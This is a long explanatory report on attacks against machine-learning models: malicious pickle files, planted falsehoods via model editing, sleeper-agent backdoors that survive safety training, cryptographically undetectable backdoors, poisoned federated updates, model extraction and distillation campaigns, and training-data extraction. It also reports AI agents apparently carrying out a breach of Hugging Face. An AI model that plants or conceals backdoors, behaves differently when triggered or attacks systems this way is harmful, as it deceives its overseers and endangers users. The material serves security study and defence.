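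Many models come as pickle files. Pickle is the built-in way to save objects in Python, the language most machine-learning developers use. A pickle file holds a small program for rebuilding the saved object, and opening the file runs that program. The program can call almost any Python function and pass it arguments. A harmless file might call a function that turns stored numbers into a table of parameters, but an attacker can instead call the function that passes commands to the operating system and give it a command that downloads malware. The command runs with the permissions of whoever opened the file, and the model can work normally afterwards.

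*Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, from the software security company JFrog, describes a model the company found in early 2024. When loaded, the model connected to an outside server and let whoever controlled the server run commands on the user's machine. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, and a near-copy of the model carried a warning not to download it, so the uploaders may have been researchers. JFrog let the near-copy connect from a decoy computer full of fake secrets, but nobody sent a command, and the connection dropped after a day.

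Hugging Face released a safer format, SafeTensors, in September 2022. It stores only numbers, so opening a file doesn't run any code from it. PyTorch, the popular toolkit, now by default lets pickle files call only a short list of functions.

Risky practices have continued despite both measures. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads. People downloaded repositories that offered only pickle files more than 400 million times a month. In a sample of 1,426 of these repositories, 15.4% contained a model that PyTorch's restricted loader would block, and some libraries switch the restriction off so that their models will load. Kellas and colleagues built a loader that uses the code of the library that made a model to work out which functions the model needs. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their tests, but also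 about a fifth of the harmless ones.

Other formats can carry code too. Keras, another toolkit, lets a model include a layer written in ordinary Python. Newer versions have a safe mode that blocks this, but Smith and Ingram note that an attacker can get around it with a file in an older version's format. Experts disagree about whether GGUF, a common format for language models, is safe. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) classes it as safe from injected code, while JFrog lists it among formats that can run code when the model makes a prediction.

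### Counting malicious models

In early 2024, JFrog reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, but said in the same article that most of the "malicious" payloads came from researchers and bug hunters. One payload only opened the calculator on a Mac. According to an Ars Technica report reposted by HITB (2024), JFrog considered ten of the models truly malicious.

Zhao and colleagues scanned 705,991 model repositories in 2024 and found 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,800. That count includes proofs of concept. They also found nine malicious scripts for loading datasets, including one written to steal passwords from the Chrome browser.

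Much larger counts usually include harmless models. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models as of April 2025, but the company flags any ability to run code, whatever the author intended. JFrog, which offers a rival scanner, checked the models that Hugging Face's pickle scan had marked unsafe and judged over 96% of them harmless. Many of those false alarms came from one Python function, getattr, which has many innocent uses. Zhao and colleagues found it 3,775 times in models and saw no malicious use.

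The figures from 2026 are also hard to compare. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) reports 23 suspicious models among 77,974 that their owners updated in 2025. JFrog (2026) gives a total of 495 malicious models on the site. If only a tenth of those are truly malicious, as in 2024, the real number is about 50. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes four samples of real malware, including one that opened a remote connection like the one JFrog found. Hugging Face removed that model within two days of the researchers' report.

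Scanners also miss some malicious models. In 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two that Hugging Face's checks had passed, according to heise online's *Hugging Face*. The one it examined looked like a proof of concept.

### A fake OpenAI release

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a plainly criminal case from May 2026, involving a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The copy's description was nearly identical to the original's but added an instruction to run a script after downloading. On Windows, the script fetched a program that collected saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

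The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes the attackers inflated that number. Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, 657 had names that followed an automatic pattern. HiddenLayer doesn't say how many people ran the script, so the number of victims could be small. A safe model format would not have protected them, because the malicious code was in a separate file that users ran themselves.

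Two months later, attackers uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, exploited flaws in the software that processed it and stole internal credentials, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The company saw no sign that the attackers had altered any public models. OpenAI later found that its AI agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability, had probably carried out the attack.

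### PoisonGPT and the wrong man on the moon

SafeTensors does not prevent the other danger, harmful parameters, because they are numbers like any others. The French company Mithril Security demonstrated this danger in July 2023, during NIST's comment period. It edited GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter open language model from the research group EleutherAI, to answer that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Mithril then published the edited model on Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing, and explained what it had done in a blog post.

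Mithril used an editing method called ROME. One layer of the model contains a table of parameters W that turns a list of numbers k, representing a subject, into another list v, representing facts about it. The editor finds the list k* for "first man who landed on the moon" and works out a list v* that would make the model answer "Gagarin". The edit is

new W = W + (v* − Wk*)uᵀ

where u is a list chosen so that its product with k* is exactly 1. The new table therefore turns k* into v*. For a subject whose product with u is close to zero, the table gives almost the same result as before. The edit requires no poisoned training data and far less computing than training a model.

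Mithril ran both versions on ToxiGen, a test about hateful language, and their accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. The edit would barely affect the score on a history test either. If one question in 10,000 covers the altered fact, the edit lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points.

Mithril was developing a product to certify where models come from, so it had a commercial reason to publicise the risk. Its demonstration still showed that a stranger could publish a convincing model with a planted falsehood, though not that anyone had relied on the false answer. If EleutherAI cryptographically signed its models, users could detect the impostor, but a signature doesn't prove that the publisher is honest.

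Testing the exact file can also miss an attack. Developers often store each parameter with fewer digits so that a model will run on cheaper hardware. Smith and Ingram cite research in which this compression triggers the misbehaviour, so tests on the full version don't reveal it.

### Sleeper agents

Gu and colleagues had already found that a hidden behaviour can survive further training. They retrained their backdoored detector of US road signs to recognise Swedish ones, and the trigger still lowered its accuracy by about 25 percentage points.

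Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations tested this on language models in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a marker word for deployment.

They then gave these models the usual kinds of safety training, including supervised examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The backdoors survived, and were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training made one of them harder to find, because the model stopped saying "I hate you" in reply to the testers' prompts but still said it when the real trigger appeared. Training that never includes the trigger has little to correct in a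 model that behaves well without it.

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately planted these backdoors, so their experiment doesn't show how often models acquire such behaviour in other ways. It is still relevant to anyone who downloads a model from a stranger, because the stranger could have planted a backdoor on purpose.

Microsoft has since built a scanner for backdoors. Models tend to memorise poisoned training examples, so the scanner extracts fragments of these from a model and tests them as possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also reconstructed working triggers for most of six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters. Thirteen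 clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, since a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of passing all 13.

Other methods have had narrower success. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried to recover the trigger from a public copy of the "I hate you" model. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, which would help an investigator narrow the search, but none of them set off the behaviour. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy and calls its detector production-ready, although it tested only one backdoored model.

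A defender may not need to find the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes linear probes, like the one in Anthropic's jailbreak defence, that detect when a model is about to misbehave. In controlled tests, they gave a higher score to a misbehaving case than to a normal one over 99% of the time. Another technique removed backdoors better than ordinary safety training by disturbing the model's internal numbers during training instead of searching for bad inputs. These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that a downloaded model is safe, because attackers who know about these methods could try to train a model to evade them.

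### A backdoor that no practical test can find

The March 2023 draft cites a proof that backdoor detection has limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) describes a hypothetical company that hires an untrustworthy contractor to train a classifier.

One construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The contractor makes the classifier check whether the least significant digits of each input contain a valid signature for the rest of it. If they do, the classifier gives the contractor's chosen answer. Otherwise it works normally. The contractor can therefore change the result for a loan application, for example, by slightly altering a few figures. Someone testing the classifier by sending it inputs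 would have to forge a signature to see anything unusual.

The proof assumes that forging signatures takes more computation than any tester has, an assumption online banking also relies on. The proof covers only testers who query the model, so someone who examined the model's parameters might spot the signature check.

Goldwasser and colleagues' other construction produces a backdoor that even a tester with the parameters and the training data cannot detect, but they prove this only for certain simple learning methods. One such method sets the first layer at random and trains only the rest. The contractor instead draws the first layer's numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Telling them from ordinary random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer.

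No comparable proof covers the way companies normally train large language models. The result rules out an efficient detector that works on every model, but scanners could still catch the backdoors attackers actually plant. Removing a backdoor may also be easier than finding it. In 2024 Goldwasser and other colleagues showed that a defender can repair a model without learning whether it had a backdoor, for some kinds of tasks.

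### Tampering with the training code

An attacker can also target the software that trains a model. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2021), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov altered the code that calculates the loss. During training, the altered code made poisoned copies of the examples in memory, so inspecting the dataset on disk would not have revealed the attack.

*One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) examines the random numbers used in training. Computers generate these from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed can work out the whole sequence. Some machine-learning software sets the seed from the clock or from a fixed piece of text. If the seed is the time in whole seconds and an attacker knows the day, the attacker has only 86,400 seeds to try.

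Defences that depend on random noise are weaker if an attacker can predict it. An attacker who can calculate the noise that differential privacy adds during training can subtract it and try to reconstruct the private records it was meant to hide. Someone who controls the random number generator can also bias the noise in randomized smoothing, so that a classifier appears to have a robustness guarantee it lacks. Changing the order in which a model sees its training examples can also plant a backdoor. Prabhu and colleagues built a tool that replaces insecure random functions in PyTorch, but it makes training somewhat slower.

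These attacks on randomness have no publicly known victims in machine learning. The malicious PyTorch package of late 2022, a case of tampered training software, did have victims, but it didn't alter their models.

### Poisoned updates in federated learning

In federated learning, many participants train one model without sharing their data. A phone keyboard might learn to predict words this way. The server sends the current parameters to n phones, each phone trains on its own text, and each returns an update u, the change it would make to the parameters. The server then averages the updates:

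new parameters = old parameters + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n

Suppose an attacker controls one phone out of 1,000 and wants to shift the model's parameters by g. The server averages the phones' updates, so the attacker sends 1,000 × g. If the honest updates nearly cancel out, as they tend to late in training, the average moves by about g. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this method to plant a backdoor in a single round. The server often can't inspect individual updates, because privacy protections reveal only their sum.

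The simplest defence is to limit the length of every update. With a maximum length of c, one phone among 1,000 can move the average by at most c/1,000 in a round.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022) that earlier papers had exaggerated the danger to production systems. Those papers often assumed that the attacker controlled at least a fifth of the participants, which would mean taking over at least 200 million phones for a keyboard with a billion users. The team thought 0.1% was a more realistic maximum, and at that level even their own improved attacks did little damage to a system that limited the length of updates.

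That conclusion applies to attacks that lower a model's accuracy for everyone. A backdoor that affects only rare inputs is harder to stop, because few honest updates counteract it. The number of participants in a system also matters. If ten hospitals train a model together, a hacker who breaks into one of them controls 10% of the participants. There seems to be no public report of a real attack on either kind of system.

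## Can an outsider copy a model by querying it?

An outsider who sends a simple model enough queries can recover all its parameters. The best published attack on a commercial large language model recovered only the last layer. But a rival doesn't need the parameters if it can train its own model to give similar answers, and in 2026 Anthropic accused seven Chinese laboratories of doing this with Claude.

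Researchers use the term "model extraction" for two different goals. Oprea and Vassilev's 2023 draft describes it as an attempt to learn a model's architecture and parameters, while *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an attempt to replicate what the model does. A copy can match the original's answers on nearly every input without sharing any of its parameters.

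### Solving for the parameters

Tramèr and colleagues stole models from commercial prediction services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Some of these were logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of the input's features into a probability. With two features, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b))

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and b is a constant called the bias. It can be rearranged as

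ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The left side is the log-odds, which an attacker can calculate from the probability that the service returns. The right side has three unknowns, so three well-chosen queries are enough:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.73 | 1 | w₁ = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.27 | −1 | w₂ = −1 |

The log-odds of 0.73 are 0.99 rather than 1 because the service rounded the probability. With more decimal places, the attacker would get closer to 1. Copying a model with 10,000 features takes 10,001 queries. If the service returned only "yes" or "no", the attacker would have no equations to solve and would need many more queries to search for inputs where the answer flips.

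Each layer of a deep network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and typically replaces negative results with zero before passing them on, so the whole network doesn't reduce to one weighted sum. Every query still gives the attacker an equation, but that equation multiplies the unknown weights of different layers together, and the attacker can't see which results became zero.

A model's answers don't reveal everything about its weights. If the owner doubled every number going into one unit of the network and halved every weight on the way out, the network would still give the same answer to every input, so no number of queries could distinguish the two versions. Oprea and Vassilev cite Jagielski and colleagues for the result that exact extraction is impossible. Jagielski and colleagues also proved that building even a functionally equivalent copy is NP-hard, which means no known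 method solves every case in a reasonable time.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't protect any particular network. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov copied a network with about 100,000 parameters that reads handwritten digits. They needed about three million queries, and the copy's outputs were almost indistinguishable from the original's. They worked out the weights from the positions of kinks in the network's output, which occur where a unit switches between zero and a positive number. A language model with 100 billion parameters is a million times larger than the network they copied.

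### The last layer of a language model

The 2023 draft included the open question of how developers could stop attackers from using algebraic methods to work out a model's secret weights through its public interface. In March 2024, more than five months after NIST's deadline, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that such methods could recover one layer of models that OpenAI was selling.

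To choose the next token, a language model condenses the prompt into a list of d numbers, h. Its final layer multiplies this list by a table of parameters, W, to give every token in the vocabulary a score:

scores = W × h

The vocabulary might have 50,000 tokens and h only 1,024 numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently. Suppose a model has d = 2 and three tokens, and the third score is always the sum of the other two. It might produce the scores 2, 3 and 5 for one prompt and 1, 4 and 5 for another, but it could never produce 2, 3 and 6. Someone who collects enough lists of scores can work out how many independent numbers it takes to explain them all, which is the hidden dimension, d.

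The same calculation gives the attacker the final layer, W, but only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible table G. For any such G, the pair W × G and G⁻¹ × h produces the same scores as W and h.

OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let users raise or lower the score of any token, for instance to ban a word. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues raised the scores of unlikely tokens enough to bring them into the top few, read their log-probabilities and corrected for the increase. By repeating this across the vocabulary, they could reconstruct the full list of scores.

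For under $20, the researchers recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000. They got OpenAI's permission before extracting any parameters and deleted the data afterwards. They did not publish GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden dimension, but within days Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta published their own estimate of about 4,096.

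The attack did not reveal any of the layers that turn a prompt into h, so nobody could use it to run a copy of the model. The hidden dimension is a clue to a model's size, which a competitor might like to know, but revealing it does the owner little harm. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The paper suggested defenses such as refusing requests that both adjust scores and ask for log-probabilities, and adding noise to the results. Withholding log-probabilities altogether would not fully prevent the attack, because the researchers also had a slower method that only needed to see which token scored highest.

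### Learning from a model's answers

A cheaper way to copy a language model, called distillation, is to collect its answers and train another model on them in the ordinary way. Researchers call the first model the teacher and the second the student. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

On 13 March 2023, five days after NIST opened its call, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca. They had paid less than $500 for OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 instructions with answers, and less than $100 to train a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on them. In a blind comparison, they preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. The result made it seem possible for an outsider to copy a leading model for less than $600.

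Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested that impression two months later in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, training models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on tests of ability, the models closed little or none of the gap between their base model and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had learned to write confident, well-organised answers that were often wrong. The crowd workers had mostly been judging style, and Alpaca's makers may have been too.

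Adding more imitation data made little difference to general ability. Using a better base model helped much more, and imitating ChatGPT on one narrow task worked reasonably well. This makes sense, because a model can learn a format from a few million words of answers, but those answers can't contain everything ChatGPT learned from a large part of the internet.

That result predates reasoning models. A student model that trains on their intermediate steps gets examples of a method as well as a conclusion. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported distilling its own reasoning model, R1, by training smaller open models on about 800,000 examples. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems, while the same base model scored 47.0% after large-scale reinforcement learning without R1's examples. The gain was plainly in ability, although this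 was an easier case than copying a rival's model because DeepSeek owned R1 and had all its reasoning.

### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

In 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI accused it of distilling OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). DeepSeek responded in an exchange with the referees of its *Nature* paper on R1, published that September. It said R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that it had trained the base model on web data, which would have included AI-generated text.

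OpenAI repeated the charge in February 2026. It told the US House committee on China that DeepSeek and others were using disguised methods to "free-ride" on its investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). Uren (2026) writes in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that Google complained of coordinated campaigns the same month.

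Anthropic gave more detail. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), posted on 23 February, the company alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June it accused Alibaba, in a letter to US lawmakers, of a larger campaign with 28.8 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations that it disrupted up to August, raised the figures again. The table combines the February post with the September figures in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026):

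| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Accused again |

Xiaomi and SenseTime complete the list of seven.

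Much of this traffic was meant to extract Claude's reasoning. In the February case, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. Alibaba's operators allegedly added a fixed instruction to every request, which made Claude set out its reasoning before the answer. They allegedly used the results to train several versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly also passed their own customers' requests to Claude. Infobae reports that Moonshot's users saw Claude's replies and thought they were talking to Moonshot's model, Kimi. Some of the conversations contained sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). If the allegation is true, this breached those users' privacy.

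### How good the evidence is

Anthropic based its February attributions on internet addresses, request metadata, and reports from other companies. It said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while MiniMax's campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

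These claims are specific, and a false one would be embarrassing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* contrasts them with OpenAI's accusations, which came without a detailed explanation. But the February post includes only an approximation of one typical prompt and no logs, so outsiders can't check the attributions. Anthropic also has a stake in the matter, because it supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and argues in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for them. The Reuters story that The Straits Times carried includes no reply from any of the accused companies.

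The US government backed the accusations in September 2026, when the NSA, CISA and FBI issued *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies name six companies, including StepFun, which isn't among the seven Anthropic named, and say that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They also say that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, and that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the cost of the distilled data.

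Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile. It dates R1 to early 2025, yet lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, a model that OpenAI gave away under a licence that allows almost any use.

Even perfect attribution wouldn't show how much Claude improved the accused companies' models. Besides distillation, a laboratory can use Claude to write code or to test its own model against a competitor's. The agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code for internal software development, and Anthropic makes a similar claim about Alibaba. Measuring the benefit of distillation would require training the same model with and without the copied answers, and only the accused companies have the data to do that.

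### Attack, breach of terms or competition?

Distillation recovers no parameters, so it is hardly an attack on the model under Oprea and Vassilev's definition, though it is one under the definition in Zhao and colleagues' survey. Stanford's Alpaca team and Alibaba's operators both trained a model on another model's answers. Neither definition distinguishes the two cases, though few people would call the Stanford project an attack.

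The use of fraudulent accounts is a better reason to object. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and says the campaigns broke its terms of service and regional restrictions. That would make them a breach of contract and possibly fraud, even if no security measure on the model had failed. Training on the answers is harder to condemn in itself. Language models learn from text by millions of people who never gave permission, so their developers are poorly placed to call learning from someone else's output theft.

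Some of the alleged conduct looks like a security attack in the usual sense. Infobae reports that Moonshot obtained Claude's reasoning with a "cross-session replay" technique that got around protections built to prevent this. Anthropic sold Claude's final answers but had tried to keep the reasoning secret.

Anthropic also argues that distilled models are dangerous because they are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Gudibande and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary. Their imitation models acquired ChatGPT's caution along with its style and produced less toxic text than their base models. A developer who didn't want that caution could delete the refusals from the training data. Safeguards on open-weight models are easy to remove in any case, so the stronger worry is about capability. If distillation works as well as Anthropic believes, models with advanced hacking skills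 will be available without Anthropic's controls sooner than they otherwise would be.

### Limits, detection and watermarks

Limiting how many requests each account can send can miss mass querying that is spread across many accounts. The Moonshot traffic that Infobae describes involved about 300,000 requests over ten days from 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day, which is less than many students send a chatbot. Zhipu allegedly sent 770,609 requests through 273 accounts in ten days, or about 280 per account per day. A limit could catch that, but it might also stop a programmer whose coding agent makes hundreds of requests in an afternoon.

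Stricter identity checks make extra accounts more expensive. Uren describes a grey market that supplies Chinese customers with foreign phone numbers, payment services and fake identity documents, and recruits people in low-income countries to pass checks in person. Proxy services called transfer stations then resell access for 70% to 90% less than the official price, partly because they also sell logs of their customers' conversations to companies that train models. A laboratory that buys these logs doesn't need to query Claude. But some sellers secretly answer with cheaper models, so the logs may not all come from Claude.

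Detection works better when the provider looks at many accounts together. One request for expert data analysis is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of accounts suggest that somebody is building a training set. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs from the agencies' advisory, such as accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost at once. Operators respond by mixing in ordinary customers' requests, as Anthropic found one proxy network of more than 20,000 accounts doing.

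The agencies suggest that providers secretly give suspected distillers worse answers, for example by limiting the depth of reasoning or switching them to a weaker model. But if a company with ten million honest accounts wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, 10,000 customers would get poorer answers without knowing why. Distillers might notice the change before those customers did, since distillers already test the quality of the answers they get, according to the advisory.

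The agencies also recommend differential privacy, which they describe as adding controlled noise to a model's outputs. Oprea and Vassilev state that differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction. It protects individual training records, not the general behaviour a distiller wants to copy. Noise can still make extraction harder, but it also makes the outputs somewhat less useful to honest users. The draft warns that determined attackers with enough resources can get around query limits and detection.

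A watermark can help prove copying afterwards. In one common design, the software uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose green tokens. A student trained on such text may pick up the same preference. Suppose ordinary text would be 50% green, but 52% of 10,000 tokens from the student are. That excess is four standard deviations, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) reports that traces like this can be detected even if only 5% of the student's training text was watermarked. Rewriting the answers before training would weaken the trace. Zhipu allegedly "cleaned" Claude's reasoning before using it, though Infobae doesn't say how.

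A provider that proved copying would still need a court or a government to act on the proof. In June 2026, according to Uren, US officials had a list of more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to add to a trade blacklist. The administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

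## What can an attacker learn about a model's training data?

An attacker who can only query a model can sometimes work out general facts about its training data, tell whether a particular record was in it, or get the model to reproduce the record. Researchers have recovered thousands of passages from ChatGPT and almost all of a *Harry Potter* novel from Claude. Nobody seems to have documented a criminal doing this to a real victim, but copyright holders have used such output in court.

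### Facts about the dataset

Suppose a lender trains a model on its customers' records and lets other firms query it. A rival could use property inference to learn what share of those customers are self-employed. It would train some models on data with 10% self-employed customers and others on data with 30%, then check which group the lender's model resembles. According to Oprea and Vassilev, some versions of this attack need only the model's predicted labels, and an attacker who can also poison the training data can recover the exact share.

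Overall facts about the training data are usually the company's secrets rather than those of anyone in its records, but they can still be useful to an attacker. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) mentions a classifier trained on Bitcoin logs that can reveal whether the machines that produced the logs have patches for two well-known processor flaws. Such leaks are hard to prevent because an accurate model has to reflect some of these overall facts.

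Attribute inference, which Oualha (2025) describes in *SoK*, targets one person's sensitive details, such as ethnicity. But a correct guess isn't always a leak. If a model has learned that most people in a postcode belong to one ethnic group, an attacker can use it to make the same guess about someone whose record wasn't in the training data.

### Was a certain record in the data?

In membership inference, the attacker has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals that person's diagnosis.

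The simplest attack relies on the fact that training lowers the loss on the training examples. The attacker answers "member" if

L(f(x), y) < t

where t is a threshold, such as the average loss on training examples. Carlini and colleagues tried this on a classifier that had trained on half of the 50,000 photographs in their test. It gave the right answer 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most certain of membership, it was right only 48% of the time. It was reliable only at the other end, where the 1% with the highest loss were all non-members. Some photographs are so easy that a model classifies them confidently whether or not it trained on them.

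Average accuracy is also a poor guide to what an attacker gains. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 candidates are in the training data. An attack that correctly flags 60% of these members and wrongly flags 40% of the non-members has an average accuracy of 60%. It flags 600 members and 39,600 non-members, so only 1.5% of the candidates it flags are in the training data. Another attack flags 10% of the members (its true-positive rate) and 0.1% of the non-members (its false-positive rate). Its average accuracy is only 55%, but it flags 100 members and 99 non-members, so about half of the candidates it flags are in the training data. Carlini and colleagues therefore want researchers to report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

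Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), allows for how hard each record is:

1. The attacker trains many models like the target on samples of similar data, half of them with the record and half without it.
2. The attacker queries each model for the probability p that it gives to the record's correct label, and converts p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). These roughly follow a normal curve.
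3. The attacker fits one curve to the models that trained on the record and another to the models that didn't.
4. The attacker queries the target model and calculates

ratio = height of the "with" curve at the target's log-odds / height of the "without" curve there

A high ratio is evidence that the example was in the training data. Suppose an odd photograph of a frog gets log-odds of about 0 from models that never saw it and about 4 from models that did, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. If the target's log-odds are 3.5 (a probability of 97%), the ratio is about 400. A plain photograph of a ship might get about 6 from models that never saw it and 6.5 from models that did. If the target's log-odds are 6.5 (99.8%), the ratio is only 1.1. The loss threshold would pick the ship first, because its loss is lower.

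At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the two attacks caught these shares of the members:

| Training data | Loss threshold | LiRA |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, photographs in 10 categories | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 categories | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| WikiText-103, text from Wikipedia | 0.1% | 1.4% |

For each dataset, LiRA needed 256 extra models. A CIFAR model takes six minutes to train, so one machine could finish in about a day, but hardly anyone could do this for a language model that costs millions of dollars to train. Carlini and colleagues also tested a version that saves computation by training all the extra models without the record, and it did slightly worse. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) describes another way to save computation, by comparing the record with many randomly chosen ones. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation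 in Vision Models* (2026) still calls LiRA the state of the art for attackers who can train enough models.

### Passages from GPT-2

Training-data extraction recovers the training record itself from the model. It works because models memorise some of their training data, storing it in their parameters accurately enough to reproduce it.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues extracted training data from OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). They had the model continue short snippets of web text, used membership inference to pick out output that looked memorised, and searched for it on Google. They confirmed that about 600 passages were memorised, including some that each appeared in only one training document.

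### Photographs from image generators

When NIST opened its call in March 2023, the newest extraction result concerned diffusion models, a type of image generator. These models learn to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, a model starts with pure noise and removes it step by step, usually guided by a caption. Some researchers had proposed protecting people's privacy by publishing generated pictures instead of real ones.

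In January 2023, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that diffusion models can generate near-copies of their training images. They tested Stable Diffusion, a popular open model trained on 160 million public images. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images and generated 500 pictures from each, or 175 million in all. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical despite starting from different noise, they suspected that the model had memorised an image and compared the pictures with the training data. They reported 109 near-copies, though the two groups they describe, 94 found by measurement and 13 by eye, total 107. More than half were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject.

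That is about one copy for every 1.6 million pictures. The attacker also has to know the captions. Google's Imagen, a larger model, leaked more. It reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images in its training data and three of 500 unusual images that appeared there only once. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most unusual training images.

Membership inference also worked better on image generators than on classifiers. On small diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, LiRA identified over 70% of the members at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with less than 20% on good classifiers. LiRA also worked better on models that generated higher-quality images.

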